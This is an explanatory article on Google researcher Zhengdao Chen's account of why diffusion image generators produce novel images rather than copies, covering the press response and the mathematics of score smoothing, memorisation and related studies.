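# Google's claim that mathematics explains the creativity of AI image generators

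## What Google claimed and how Creative Bloq answered

Image generators such as DALL·E, Imagen and Stable Diffusion use diffusion models, which produce images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. These models learn from a finite set of training images, yet they usually produce images that are not in that set. On 15 July 2026 Google Research published an explanation for this by its research scientist Zhengdao Chen, *Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models*. Chen (2026) traced the new images to a side effect of the way neural networks learn, and called the ability to produce them "creativity". On 26 July the design magazine Creative Bloq published a response by the journalist Tom May, *Google thinks maths proves its AI is genuinely creative… but is it?* May accepted the mathematics but disputed the use of the word "creativity".

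The mathematics is about image generators, and no AI produced it. Chen worked it out as the sole author of a paper for ICLR 2026, one of the main machine learning conferences. AI systems can now prove theorems. In December 2026 an unreleased Google model settled a number theory conjecture from 1984, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *刚刚，谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). Chen's work is unrelated, though readers can easily connect the two when they see a headline containing "Google", "maths" and "AI".

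The explanation is roughly that a program removing noise perfectly, based only on its training set, would always produce an exact copy of a training image. Neural networks learn a blurred version of the rule for removing noise perfectly, which lets some outputs end up between the training images.

### From "hypothesis" to "proved"

Chen's explanation of where the novelty comes from is worded more confidently in the magazine than in the paper.

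The most guarded wording is in an early version of the paper. In *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing*, Chen (2025) examined "the hypothesis" that the models' "generalization ability" comes from a blurred rule whose outputs fall between the training examples. The abstract of the conference version, titled *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, keeps the word "hypothesis" but replaces "generalization ability" with "such creativity". The early version did use "creative" in its introduction, but in quotation marks and preceded by "in a sense". In both versions, Chen says the work demonstrates that a blurred rule *can* lead to in-between outputs when the training examples are evenly spaced along a straight line, which is much narrower than the hypothesis. Chen calls the production of these in-between points interpolation, and concedes in the closing section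 that the setup is "vastly simplified" compared with real-world use.

Chen's blog post makes a stronger claim at the start than at the end. Its one-sentence summary begins "We show" and presents the hypothesis, that a diffusion model's creativity is a mathematical consequence of the blurring, as a finding. Further down, Chen writes "We discovered". In the conclusion, Chen is more cautious, writing that the findings "suggest" that creativity "might actually be a predictable mathematical result" and calling the work "an initial effort". But in the same paragraph Chen also writes of having shown that the behaviour is "fundamentally rooted in how neural networks learn". Readers who see only the summary will come away with a different idea of what Google has established than readers who start from the conclusion, which is the better guide to the paper.

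May opens the article by reporting that Google says it has "proved, mathematically" that image generators invent new images and don't merely copy. Chen's post does not contain the word "proved". More importantly, May presents the creation of new images as the thing Google proved, whereas Chen takes it as known that diffusion models do this and asks why. An explanation of why a generator can depart from its training set is not evidence that any particular commercial generator always does so, and Chen's experiments used small networks built to test the theory.

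The headline goes even further with "genuinely creative", a phrase Chen never uses, and with "its AI", which suggests that the claim concerns Google's own products. Creative Bloq illustrated the piece with a promotional picture for Nano Banana, Google's image generator, although Chen's post names no Google product. The body of May's article is more careful than the top. It mostly uses "Google argues", and its summary of the mechanism is accurate but incomplete.

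### What Chen means by creativity

The post's summary defines creativity as a diffusion model's "ability to generate novel data, rather than just memorize its training set".

Taken literally, this is a very low bar, since a screen of random static is also novel data and nobody would call it creative. Chen evidently means more than that, because he or she goes on to say that the new images should be "plausible", "meaningful" or "realistic looking", and describes the model as balancing quality and novelty. So the working definition is something like *new and still recognisable as the right kind of thing*. It doesn't require intention, effort or value. It applies just as well to molecules as to pictures, and Chen mentions drug discovery alongside image generation.

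Researchers who study diffusion models were already using "creativity" as shorthand for not copying before Google's post. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) used the word in its title and offered a different explanation of the same puzzle. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity* (2025), which reported on that work a year before Google's post, used the word throughout, once with "so-called" in front of it.

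Shorthand that specialists understand can still mislead readers of a company's public blog, and Chen's post sometimes relies on the everyday meaning of "creative". Chen contrasts a "retrieval tool" with a "creative engine" and hopes that future models will "remain creative engines". If "creative" meant only "does not copy", then "creative engine" would mean only that the model is not a retrieval tool. May's complaint that the word implies more than Google has justified therefore has some merit here.

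### May's answer, and who else replied

The mathematics looks solid to May, and he thinks it usefully corrects the belief that image generators stitch together stolen fragments. But he argues that it doesn't show the results are creative in a sense a working artist would recognise, because a model that settles between two training images has nothing to express and no problem it is trying to solve. He also argues that explaining how a model avoids copying any single picture doesn't settle whether a company should have trained it on artists' work without permission or payment.

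Neither Google nor Chen appears to have replied, and the exchange seems to have drawn little signed comment from other researchers or artists. One exception is guillermopower's newsletter post *THE SAME MATH THAT MAKES AI CREATIVE*, which starts from a country music concert at Wembley Stadium where songs the writer had never heard sounded oddly familiar. Like May, guillermopower readily accepts Chen's account, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion from it. If the model only blends existing patterns, guillermopower argues, people do a great deal of that too, in pop songs, video games and murder mysteries, so calling the process "interpolation" is no reason to deny that it is creative.

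That idea predates Google's post. Benjamin Hoover, a machine learning researcher at Georgia Tech and IBM, told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that human and AI creativity "may not be so different", because both assemble things from what they have encountered before. May and the newsletter writer disagree about what people do when they make things, which Chen's mathematics does not address.

### How a diffusion model turns noise into a picture

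A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels needs 3,072 of them, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Mathematicians treat such a list as the coordinates of a single point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Nobody can visualise that space, but distance and direction still make sense in it. Nearly identical photographs are points close together, and changing a picture slightly moves its point slightly.

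Almost every point in this space is an image of static, like the picture on an untuned television. Recognisable images occupy a tiny region that researchers call the data manifold, which Chen compares to a sheet tucked inside a larger space. To make a new image, the program has to find a point on the sheet, but its only information about where the sheet lies is the training set, a scatter of points on it.

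In *Tracing the Principles Behind Modern Diffusion Models*, Lai, Song and colleagues reduce the method to one idea: begin with noise, then gradually move a cloud of samples until it resembles real data. To learn which way to move the samples, a program trains on photographs to which its developers have added random noise at every pixel. The amount of noise is called the noise level. At a low level, a photograph of a cat looks grainy, and at the highest level nothing of the cat remains. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph, calls this gradual corruption the "forward process".

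A neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, then receives the noisy picture and estimates how to clean it. The training procedure compares the estimate with the right answer and adjusts the settings to shrink the error. It repeats this across the whole training set and all noise levels. To generate an image, the program runs the process in reverse. It starts with pure static, gets a correction from the network, applies a small part of it, lowers the noise level a little, and repeats until no noise is left.

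The score function supplies these corrections. For any noisy point, at any noise level, it gives the direction towards more likely data and the strength of the pull. Chen asks readers to imagine gas particles scattered through a room, with a force field pulling each one until together they form a meaningful shape. Each particle represents a whole image being generated, and the final shape represents the range of images the model can produce. The analogy is good but easy to get slightly wrong. May's version, in which an "invisible hand" pulls scattered dots towards a shape, sounds as if the dots were pixels, and guillermopower says outright that the function tells each pixel where to go. Pixels actually stay in place and change colour as the point representing the whole image moves.

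Chen's analysis leaves out the written prompt, which commercial systems use to steer the process towards, say, a dog in a cowboy hat. The post refers to other researchers' work on generation guided by prompts.

If the force field is exactly the one that the training set implies, every particle comes to rest on a training image, and the program produces a copy. This is memorisation, and it makes the success of diffusion models look paradoxical. "If they worked perfectly, they should just memorize," the physicist Giulio Biroli told Quanta Magazine. The magazine compared the process to shredding a painting into dust and then patching the dust together again. One would expect to get the same painting back, but a diffusion model regularly produces a different one.

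Chen explains the paradox by interpolation. The trained network produces a softer force field than the exact one, an effect called score smoothing. Between training images, this field pulls particles towards any single image more weakly than the exact field would, so some particles stop in the gap. May writes of the "mathematical midpoint" between two images, but in Chen's account particles can stop anywhere in the gap, and the midpoint has no special status.

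Averaging two photographs of cats pixel by pixel produces a double exposure rather than a picture of a third cat. For interpolation to explain realistic new images, the in-between points have to stay on the sheet of recognisable pictures and not cut across the empty space around it. Chen's summary includes this condition when it says that the model interpolates "along the hidden data manifold". The paper's theorems establish this for the simplest case, where the sheet is a straight line with evenly spaced training points. For circles and curved surfaces, Chen relies on experiments in spaces of up to 20 dimensions, whereas even a very small colour picture has 3,072.

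## Why a perfectly trained image generator would only copy

A short calculation shows why the exact force field brings every particle to rest on a training image, and what a neural network would have to get wrong to produce anything else.

### Running the noise backwards

*On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, Chen's conference paper, uses one of the simplest forward processes, which adds noise to an image and changes nothing else. If x(0) is a clean image, its noisy version at noise level t is

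x(t) = x(0) + √t · z

where z is a list of independent random numbers, one for each coordinate of the image, drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise in each coordinate then has variance t.

Let p(x, t) be the probability density of noisy images, meaning how thickly they cluster around the point x at noise level t. The score is the gradient of the logarithm of this density:

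s(x, t) = ∇ log p(x, t)

A gradient points in the direction a quantity rises fastest, so the score points towards places where noisy images are more common. Because of the logarithm, the score measures relative change, so it can be large even where noisy images are extremely rare.

Adding noise spreads the cloud of images outwards, much as ink spreads in water. Each particle moves at random, but more of them leave a crowded region than enter it, so the cloud as a whole flows away from its dense parts. A smooth flow with no randomness can reproduce this spreading exactly:

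dx/dt = −½ s(x, t)

Researchers call this the probability flow equation. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* states the underlying theorem, that the smooth flow and the random noising process have the same density at every noise level, even though individual particles take different paths. Since the flow involves no chance, a program can run it in reverse, from a high noise level down to zero. The theorem also covers the random version that some generators use, which applies the full score and adds a little fresh noise at each step.

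With only one training image, y, the equation is easy to solve. The density is a bell curve centered at y, and the score is (y − x)/t. In the reverse flow, the distance between the particle and y shrinks in proportion to √t, so it reaches zero when the noise does. A generator that has learned this score perfectly can therefore produce only y.

### The exact score as a weighted pull

Now suppose there are n training images, y₁ to yₙ. A noisy image is equally likely to have started as any of them, so the density at noise level t is the average of n bell curves, each with its peak at one training image. Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives a closed formula:

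s(x, t) = [w₁(y₁ − x) + … + wₙ(yₙ − x)] / t

Each training image yₖ pulls the noisy point x towards itself with a weight wₖ, which is the probability that x started out as yₖ. This weight equals exp(−|x − yₖ|² / 2t) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the training images, so nearby images get more weight than distant ones.

Because the weights add up to 1, the score simplifies to (ŷ − x)/t, where ŷ is the weighted average of the training images. This average is the best guess of the clean image behind the noisy one, meaning the guess with the smallest expected squared error. At high noise levels, the weights are nearly equal, and the guess is close to the average of the whole training set. At low noise levels, almost all the weight falls on the training image nearest to x, which is why *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) describes generation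 with the exact score as essentially nearest-neighbour retrieval.

Nothing in the formula requires a neural network. Anyone with the training set and enough computing time could evaluate it directly.

### Two training points

Chen's smallest example has one coordinate and two training points, at −1 and +1. The best guess then simplifies to tanh(x/t), where tanh is an S-shaped function that climbs from −1 to +1 and passes through 0 in the middle. The exact score is

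s(x, t) = (tanh(x/t) − x) / t

For a noisy point at x = 0.2, slightly closer to +1 than to −1, the formula gives these values:

| Noise level t | Probability that the point started at +1 | Best guess of the origin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.20 | −0.003 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.96 | 7.6 |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 1.00 | 80 |

At t = 1, the noise is so large that a position of 0.2 tells us little about where the point started. The two pulls almost cancel, and the score is close to zero. At t = 0.1, a point that started at −1 would very rarely have moved as far as 0.2, so the guess is nearly +1 and the pull to the right is strong.

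The table keeps the point fixed at 0.2, but during generation the point moves. A point at 0.2 when t = 1 reaches about 0.59 by t = 0.1 and 0.87 by t = 0.01, and it arrives at +1 when the noise reaches zero. The score at the midpoint is always zero, so no point crosses it, and all points on the right end at +1 while those on the left end at −1.

At low noise levels, the score changes abruptly around the midpoint. At t = 0.01, it jumps from about −95 at x = −0.05 to about +95 at x = +0.05. A neural network learns only a smoother version of this jump.

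### Why every path ends on a training image

Kamb and Ganguli explain the collapse onto a single image as positive feedback. As a noisy point moves closer to one training image, the probability that it came from that image rises. The higher probability strengthens the pull towards that image, which brings the point closer still. They describe the process as a "guessing game" about which image the point came from, and the feedback quickly concentrates all the probability on one image.

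A generator that uses the exact score memorises its training images. Its reverse flow passes through the same probability densities as the noising process, in the opposite order. The noising process starts from the training set, with each image equally likely, so the reverse flow must end with that same distribution.

This argument concerns the whole cloud of particles. In *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*, Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) followed the paths of individual particles. They divided the space into cells, each containing the points closer to one training image than to any other. They proved that a particle ends up either on a training image or on a boundary between cells, wherever it starts. A particle that settles inside a cell approaches that cell's training image at the same rate as the remaining noise shrinks.

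The boundaries are an exception, though a negligible one. With two training points in a plane, a particle that starts on the line halfway between them is pulled equally toward both and ends at the midpoint. Baptista and colleagues conjectured that a random starting point has zero probability of leading to a boundary, and their simulations supported this. The reversal argument also supports the conjecture, because the training set gives the boundaries no weight.

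Li, Chen and Li (2024), in *A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model*, proved the corresponding result for a random version of the reverse process. (This Chen is Shi Chen of the University of Wisconsin-Madison.) They also showed that starting from pure noise instead of a heavily noised training set adds only a small error, which shrinks exponentially as the noising process gets longer. To demonstrate the result on real pictures, they used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Their generator used the exact formula for these images instead of a neural network. Its outputs were recognisable copies of training photographs with some noise left on them.

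### Would more training images help?

"Exact" here means exact for the training set. If a program had the score for all possible cat photographs, not just the ones it was trained on, the same reverse process would produce new images of cats. A larger training set brings the two scores closer, so one might hope that enough data would prevent copying.

Images would need more training examples than anyone could collect. In one case that Li and colleagues analysed, where the data lie within a bounded region, the number of examples that guarantees a good match grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Even a tiny picture has thousands of coordinates. Kamb and Ganguli also conclude that the number needed grows exponentially.

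A close match would not rule out copying either, as Li and colleagues point out in their paper's title. A program that picks photographs at random from a vast archive produces a realistic mix of subjects, but every picture already exists. The usual mathematical guarantees for diffusion models measure how realistic the mix is, so a generator can satisfy them and still produce only slightly noisy copies.

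### Training aims at the exact score

In practice, the network learns from examples, without the formula for the exact score. For a training image y and its noisy version x, the target is (y − x)/t, which points from x back to y. The loss is the average squared difference between this target and the network's output.

The same noisy point can come from different images, so this target varies. In the two-point example, with x = 0.2 and t = 1, the target is +0.8 in about 60% of cases and −1.2 in the other 40%. No single output can match both. The average target, about −0.003, gives the smallest average squared error, and it equals the exact score in the table.

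The same reasoning applies at every point and every noise level. Baptista and colleagues proved that the practical loss equals the average squared distance from the exact score plus a constant that the network can't affect. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) derives the same relationship. Because Gaussian noise gives every region a nonzero probability, any smooth function that differs from the exact score has a higher loss than the exact score does.

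This makes diffusion models unlike many other neural networks. An image classifier can fit every training example perfectly and still classify new photographs well. Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a diffusion model can't do both, because a perfect fit means copying. They also note that its loss can't fall to zero even at the optimum. The two-point example shows why, since the target still varies when the network gives the best possible answer.

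Researchers broadly agree that any novelty from a standard diffusion model therefore depends on the network missing its training target. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) attributes any creativity in these models to "the failure to perfectly optimize the training objective". The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) compares an arbitrarily large, fully optimised model to a simple database of its training data. A network can miss the target even when training goes well, because a particular network may be unable to represent the exact score.

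Missing the target is not enough for useful novelty, though, since the error must also leave the particles on the sheet of recognisable pictures.

The copying result also depends on the standard generation procedure, which removes all the noise. *An Optimization Framework for Denoising Generation* (2026) analyses a procedure that always keeps a minimum amount of smoothing. It proves that, for training points on a regular grid in a flat subspace, this procedure can use exact scores and still produce varied points some distance from every training example.

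### Why stopping the denoising early doesn't help

One might try to avoid copying by stopping the standard process shortly before the noise reaches zero. Many programs already stop early because the exact score grows without limit as t approaches zero, which makes it hard to compute with.

With the exact score, though, the reverse flow has the same density as the noised training set at every noise level. A program that stops at t = 0.01 therefore produces training images plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.01. In the two-point example, the outputs scatter around −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. They are new numbers, but they don't fill the gap between the training points.

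In photographs, the leftover noise appears as grain across all the pixels. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* points out that this noise spreads in every direction, including off the sheet of recognisable images. Stopping earlier adds more grain to the same pictures. Li and colleagues tried two stopping points on CIFAR-10 and got noisy copies at both.

"Early stopping" can also mean ending the training early, before the network has had time to fit the exact score closely. Marion and Wu argue that this does prevent copying in large models, because the training time needed before memorisation begins grows in proportion to the size of the training set. A network whose training ended early supplies a different score throughout the generation of an image, whereas halting the denoising early keeps the exact score and only leaves some of the noise in place.

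## How training smooths the score function

A trained network differs from the exact score mainly in the gaps between training examples. Errors there add almost nothing to the training loss, and the network would need large weights to reproduce the exact score's steep change there.

### Errors in the gap cost almost nothing

In the earlier example with training points at −1 and +1, suppose the noise level is t = 0.01. Near each point, the exact score is a straight line with a slope of −1/t, or −100. Around the midpoint, it rises with a slope of about 9,900, and nearly all of the rise happens within 0.03 of zero.

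Training almost never produces a noisy point in that stretch. The noise has a standard deviation of √t = 0.1, so the midpoint is ten standard deviations from both examples. Even a billion noisy samples would almost certainly include none that far from the example they came from. The loss is an average over these samples, so the network's output near the midpoint has almost no effect on it.

In principle, the exact score still has the lowest loss, but the loss of a function that crosses the gap more gently is so close that the difference would not affect any realistic training run. Something other than the loss must therefore determine the function's shape in the gap, and in Chen's theory it is weight decay.

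### What weight decay penalises

*On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* analyses a two-layer ReLU network, one of the simplest kinds of neural network. With one number as input, each of its hidden units computes

a · max(0, wx + b)

which is zero on one side of some point and a straight line on the other. The network adds up many such units. Its graph therefore consists of straight pieces, and each unit bends the graph at one point, changing the slope there by |a·w|.

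Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, which has roughly the same effect as adding the sum of their squares to the loss as a penalty. A unit with input weight w and output weight a adds a² + w² to this penalty. Doubling w and the bias b while halving a leaves the function unchanged, so many pairs of weights give the same bend. The pair with the smallest penalty has a and w of equal size and adds 2|a·w|, twice the change in slope. The network's total penalty is then proportional to the total bending in the graph of its function.

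Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, established the general version of this for networks with an unlimited number of hidden units. If the biases and one added straight line go unpenalised, controlling the size of the weights amounts to controlling

R[f] = ∫ |f″(x)| dx

where f″ is the second derivative of the learned function f, or the rate at which its slope changes. Chen calls R a measure of non-smoothness. A straight line costs nothing, however steep it is. A bend costs as much as the change in slope, whether it is a sharp corner or a gradual curve.

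At t = 0.01, the exact score has a large penalty because its slope rises from −100 to 9,900 and then falls back. The penalty is 2/t², or 20,000.

### The substitute problem and the smoothed score

Predicting exactly which function a network will learn is very hard, so Chen instead analyses which function has the smallest R among all those whose score error is below some small number ε. The functions may have corners, but only finitely many.

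The score error is t times the average squared difference from the exact score. Multiplying by t puts errors at different noise levels on a common scale. At low noise, a network that always output zero would have an error of about 1, so ε = 0.01 allows one per cent of that.

Chen's candidate for a near-solution is the smoothed score, which has three straight pieces:

| Range of x | Smoothed score |
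|---|---|
| x ≤ −1 + δ | −(x + 1)/t |
| between −1 + δ and 1 − δ | [δ/(1 − δ)] · x/t |
| x ≥ 1 − δ | −(x − 1)/t |

The outer pieces are the ordinary pull towards the nearer example, and the middle piece is a ramp joining them. The width δ equals κ√t, where κ is a constant and √t is the standard deviation of the noise. So κ is the number of standard deviations that the ordinary pull extends from each example into the gap.

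With κ = 2 and t = 0.01, δ is 0.2, and the two scores compare as follows:

| Position x | Exact score | Smoothed score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

Near the middle, smoothing reduces the pull to a small fraction of its exact value, but the score error is only about 0.009. Smoothing also lowers the penalty R from 20,000 to 250.

The word "blurring" describes this function literally. Chen shows that the same three pieces result from taking a version of the exact score with a vertical jump at zero and replacing each value with the average over a window that extends 1 − δ to either side.

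### What Proposition 1 proves

Chen's Proposition 1 applies to any ε below 0.015 and any κ above a minimum that depends on ε (about 2.05 for ε = 0.01). For these values, at all sufficiently low noise levels, the smoothed score has an error below ε and a penalty less than 1 + 8√ε times the smallest penalty of any allowed function.

Most of the proof establishes a lower bound on the penalty. Noisy points cluster around the two examples, so any function with a small error must have a slope close to −1/t near each of them. It must therefore be negative just to the right of −1 and positive just to the left of +1, so it has to rise somewhere in between. Its slope goes from about −1/t to above zero and back to about −1/t, so the penalty is at least about 2/t, less an allowance for the permitted error. The smoothed score has a penalty of 2/((1 − δ)t), which also approaches 2/t because δ shrinks as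 the noise does.

At ε = 0.01 the guaranteed factor is 1.8, so the smoothed score's penalty is at most 80 per cent above the minimum. The factor is 1.08 at ε = 0.0001 and almost 2 at the limit of ε = 0.015. The exact score's penalty is far larger, exceeding the smoothed score's by a factor of roughly 1/t, which grows without limit as the noise falls.

The proposition holds for every κ above the minimum, so it can't be used to predict how much smoothing a network will do. It also doesn't require the ramp to be symmetrical. If the ordinary pull extended two standard deviations from one example and four from the other, the ramp would cross zero about a third of the way across the gap, and at low noise the penalty would still be close to 2/t.

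Another gap is that, when the data have more than one coordinate, the theorem concerns a quantity that only resembles what weight decay penalises. Chen extends the proposition to this case with a new penalty, which measures the bending along every straight line through the space and takes the largest value. But Ongie, Willett and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, found that limiting the weights of a two-layer network with several inputs corresponds to a different and more complicated penalty. Chen acknowledges the difference in a footnote.

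### Do trained networks look like the formula?

To test whether real training ends up near the smoothed score, Chen trained two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden units on the two-point example at a single noise level, t = 0.05. Each run used 80,000 steps of AdamW, a widely used training algorithm with built-in weight decay. Chen varied only the strength of the weight decay between runs.

The learned functions were nearly piecewise linear, and stronger weight decay gave a gentler slope in the middle. Chen plotted them beside four smoothed scores, with δ = 0.648, 0.548, 0.453 and 0.346, and the curves look very similar. However, Chen had tuned these values by hand to roughly match the networks. The comparison shows that the formula describes the shape well once someone has picked the width, but it doesn't show that the width can be predicted from the strength of the weight decay.

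The match also extends beyond the range that Proposition 1 covers. At t = 0.05, the four values of δ correspond to κ between about 2.9 and 1.5, but the proposition applies only when κ is at least about 1.9. The smoothed score that matches the strongest weight decay has an error of about 0.047, three times the proposition's limit. In a later experiment, Chen trained one network for a range of noise levels, and its output resembled a smoothed score with κ = 1.2.

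Chen proved that the smoothed score is a near-optimum of the substitute problem, but not that AdamW, starting from random weights and stopping after a fixed number of steps, will find a near-optimum. In experiments, small trained networks resembled the smoothed score, including in some cases where the proof doesn't apply. A further run with six unevenly spaced points gave the same qualitative result, with smoother scores under stronger weight decay.

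### Smoothing from unfinished training

Developers don't always use weight decay, and Chen found smoothing without it too. Two-layer networks trained on 4, 8 or 16 points around a circle learned scores visibly smoother than the exact score, especially along the circle.

A possible explanation is implicit regularisation, in which the training method itself favours simpler functions. Chen cites a 2020 theorem by Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach that gradient-based training of very wide two-layer networks can minimise the same penalty R without weight decay. But the theorem covers classification losses, and score learning uses a squared error. Chen treats it as a reason to suspect the effect in diffusion models and leaves the proof to future work.

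Training time is a better-tested explanation. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 celebrity photographs from the CelebA collection, reduced to 32 by 32 greyscale pixels. They used a U-Net, the standard convolutional network for image diffusion, with 4 million parameters in the main runs. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 images, measured their quality and counted the copies. They classed an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

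Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies began to appear only after about 300 steps per training image, so copying would start at around 300,000 steps with 1,000 images and at 3 million with 10,000. Training that ends after quality levels off but before copying starts gives good images without copies.

Larger training sets delay copying even when the network sees each picture equally often. The main runs couldn't establish this because each step used a batch of up to 512 pictures, so the network saw each picture less often when the set was larger. Copying started after about 300 steps per image, which is roughly 154,000 viewings of each picture for any training set larger than one batch. Bonnaire and colleagues therefore ran a version in which every step used the entire training set, so that after a given number of steps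 each picture had been seen equally often, whatever the size of the set. The onset of copying was still delayed in proportion to the size of the set.

Their explanation is that the exact score has a smooth part, which closely resembles the score for all possible faces, and an irregular part, which depends on the particular training pictures. Networks generally learn smooth functions sooner than irregular ones. They calculated the speed of learning in a simplified model with random fixed weights in the first layer and Gaussian data. When the network is much larger than the training set, learning happens on two separate timescales. The time needed to learn the smooth part doesn't depend on the number of training examples, while the time needed for the irregular part grows in proportion to that number.

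This smoothing is temporary, whereas a weight decay penalty acts throughout training. If a network is large enough to represent the exact score and has no other regularisation, further training brings it closer to copying. Larger networks also start copying sooner. Doubling the width of the U-Net roughly halved both the time it took to reach good quality and the time it took to start copying.

For the face experiments, Bonnaire and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a standard training algorithm, but most developers use Adam, which is faster. With Adam, the same two stages appeared on synthetic data after far fewer steps, so 300 steps per image is not a general constant. Their networks were also small for image generators, with between 1 million and 16 million settings.

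### Does noise in the training target help?

Chen's blog post includes *Generalization through variance* (Vastola, 2025) among the studies of implicit regularisation. The training target is random and equals the exact score only on average. The paper argues that this randomness is an important reason why diffusion models produce anything new.

The target is most random between training examples. In the two-point case at t = 0.01, the target at the midpoint is +100 or −100 with equal probability. Close to either training example, the target hardly varies, because the noisy point almost certainly came from that example. A network that learns from a limited number of noisy samples will therefore make its largest random errors between training examples.

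Vastola calculated how these errors affect the generated points on average over many training runs. The errors act like extra noise added to generation with the exact score. This noise is strongest in the gaps and tends to spread points into them. The calculation covers both linear models built on fixed features and very wide networks whose weights barely change during training. In the linear models, the effect vanishes as noisy samples accumulate unless the number of features grows with the number of samples.

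Vastola's mechanism is different from score smoothing, although Chen groups them together. In Vastola's linear models, the average of the learned scores equals the exact score, and the novelty comes from the random errors of individual networks. Chen's smoothed score differs systematically from the exact one. Vastola's effect is also less dependable. In a toy example with training points at −1, 0 and 1, the largest departures from the training set weren't obviously the best ones. In the simplest version of the theory, the extra noise can push points out of the gaps between training examples, because points spend less time where the noise is strong.

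Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025), in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, tested the idea on photographs. Flow matching is closely related to diffusion. The network learns a velocity that carries noise to an image, and the exact velocity also leads only to training images. They first measured how much the random target differs from the exact one. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the two pointed in nearly the same direction after less than a fifth of the path from noise to image, while in a two-dimensional toy dataset they differed until much later. With 3,072 coordinates, even a very noisy photograph is usually much closer to its own original than to any other, so there is little doubt about which one it came from.

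Bertrand and colleagues then removed most of the remaining randomness by averaging the target over up to 1,000 training images. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the results were no worse than with the ordinary target and generally slightly better. This is strong but not quite conclusive evidence against Vastola's mechanism as the main source of novelty in photographs, because they judged these runs by the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard score for image quality. In another of their experiments, a model trained on 1,000 pictures did well on the same score while copying its training set.

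### Limited capacity or limited time?

Bertrand and colleagues instead attribute novelty to the network's limited capacity. They trained a U-Net with 34 million parameters on sets of 10 to 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. With 10 pictures, it matched the exact velocity closely and copied the pictures. The match worsened as the training set grew, and with about 3,000 pictures or more, the generated images differed clearly from their nearest training examples.

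All these networks trained for 50,000 steps, though, and Bonnaire and colleagues found that a larger training set delays copying even when the network can memorise it. So the experiment can't show whether a network misses the exact velocity because it is too small to represent it or because it hasn't yet had time to learn it.

Another of their experiments showed when the network's failure to match the exact velocity matters. They generated images by following the exact velocity for the first part of the process and the trained network for the rest. Switching to the network a fifth of the way through produced images as new as those made by the network alone. But if they switched after two fifths or more, the result was almost the same picture that the exact velocity would have produced, so any smoothing the network did after that point came too late to create a new image.

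This fits poorly with Chen's theory, which concerns low noise levels, but doesn't refute it. Whether a noise level is low depends on how far apart the training examples are. Photographs lie so far apart that a noise level can be low in this sense even when a person would see mostly static. Still, the experiment suggests that smoothing in the final stages, where the exact score is steepest, contributes little to the novelty of real pictures.

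### Coarse features before fine ones

Wang and Pehlevan (2025), whom Chen also cites, studied a different consequence of gradual learning in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*. They split a set of images into independent patterns of variation. For faces, the patterns with the largest variance describe overall shape, while those with small variance describe fine texture. They solved the training process exactly for a linear denoiser, which cleans a noisy picture by multiplying its pixel values by fixed weights and adding the results. The time needed to learn a pattern is roughly inversely proportional to its variance, so a pattern with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long.

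Fully connected networks, in which every pixel feeds into every unit of the next layer, followed a milder version of this rule on small photographs of faces. Among patterns whose variance had to grow during training, those with a tenth of the variance took about three times as long to learn. Stopping training early would therefore leave fine details unfinished, which Wang and Pehlevan suggest might explain familiar errors such as badly drawn finger joints.

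The connection with copying is looser than Chen's citation implies. A linear denoiser depends only on the average and covariances of the training set, so it couldn't reproduce individual photographs even after unlimited training. The order of learning also essentially disappeared when Wang and Pehlevan switched to a convolutional U-Net, where patterns whose variance was growing emerged almost together. They attribute this partly to the way such networks process small neighbourhoods of pixels and partly to the networks' width. Narrow networks with 4 channels still learned the patterns in order, while those with 128 learned them almost simultaneously.

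Bonnaire and colleagues found that a convolutional U-Net trained for a long time before it began copying its training images. This is compatible with Wang and Pehlevan's result because the two findings concern different kinds of smoothness. Wang and Pehlevan compared coarse and fine patterns within pictures, while the delay in copying depends on how abruptly the score changes from one noisy picture to another.

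## How a smoothed score produces points between the training examples

Under the smoothed score, a noisy point in the gap still drifts towards the nearer training example, but the noise level may reach zero before the point gets there. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* solves this motion exactly for training points at −1 and +1, so anyone can calculate where a given point ends up.

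### Following one point through the gap

The smoothed score keeps the ordinary pull within a distance δ = κ√t of each example and puts a gentle ramp in between. Chen substitutes it into the probability flow equation and runs the flow in reverse from a low noise level t. A point x on the ramp, meaning less than 1 − δ from the centre, ends at

x / (1 − δ)

Every other point ends exactly on the nearer training example.

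With κ = 2 and t = 0.02, δ is about 0.28, so the ramp runs from −0.72 to 0.72. The two scores then send points to these places:

| Position at t = 0.02 | End point, exact score | End point, smoothed score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.98 |
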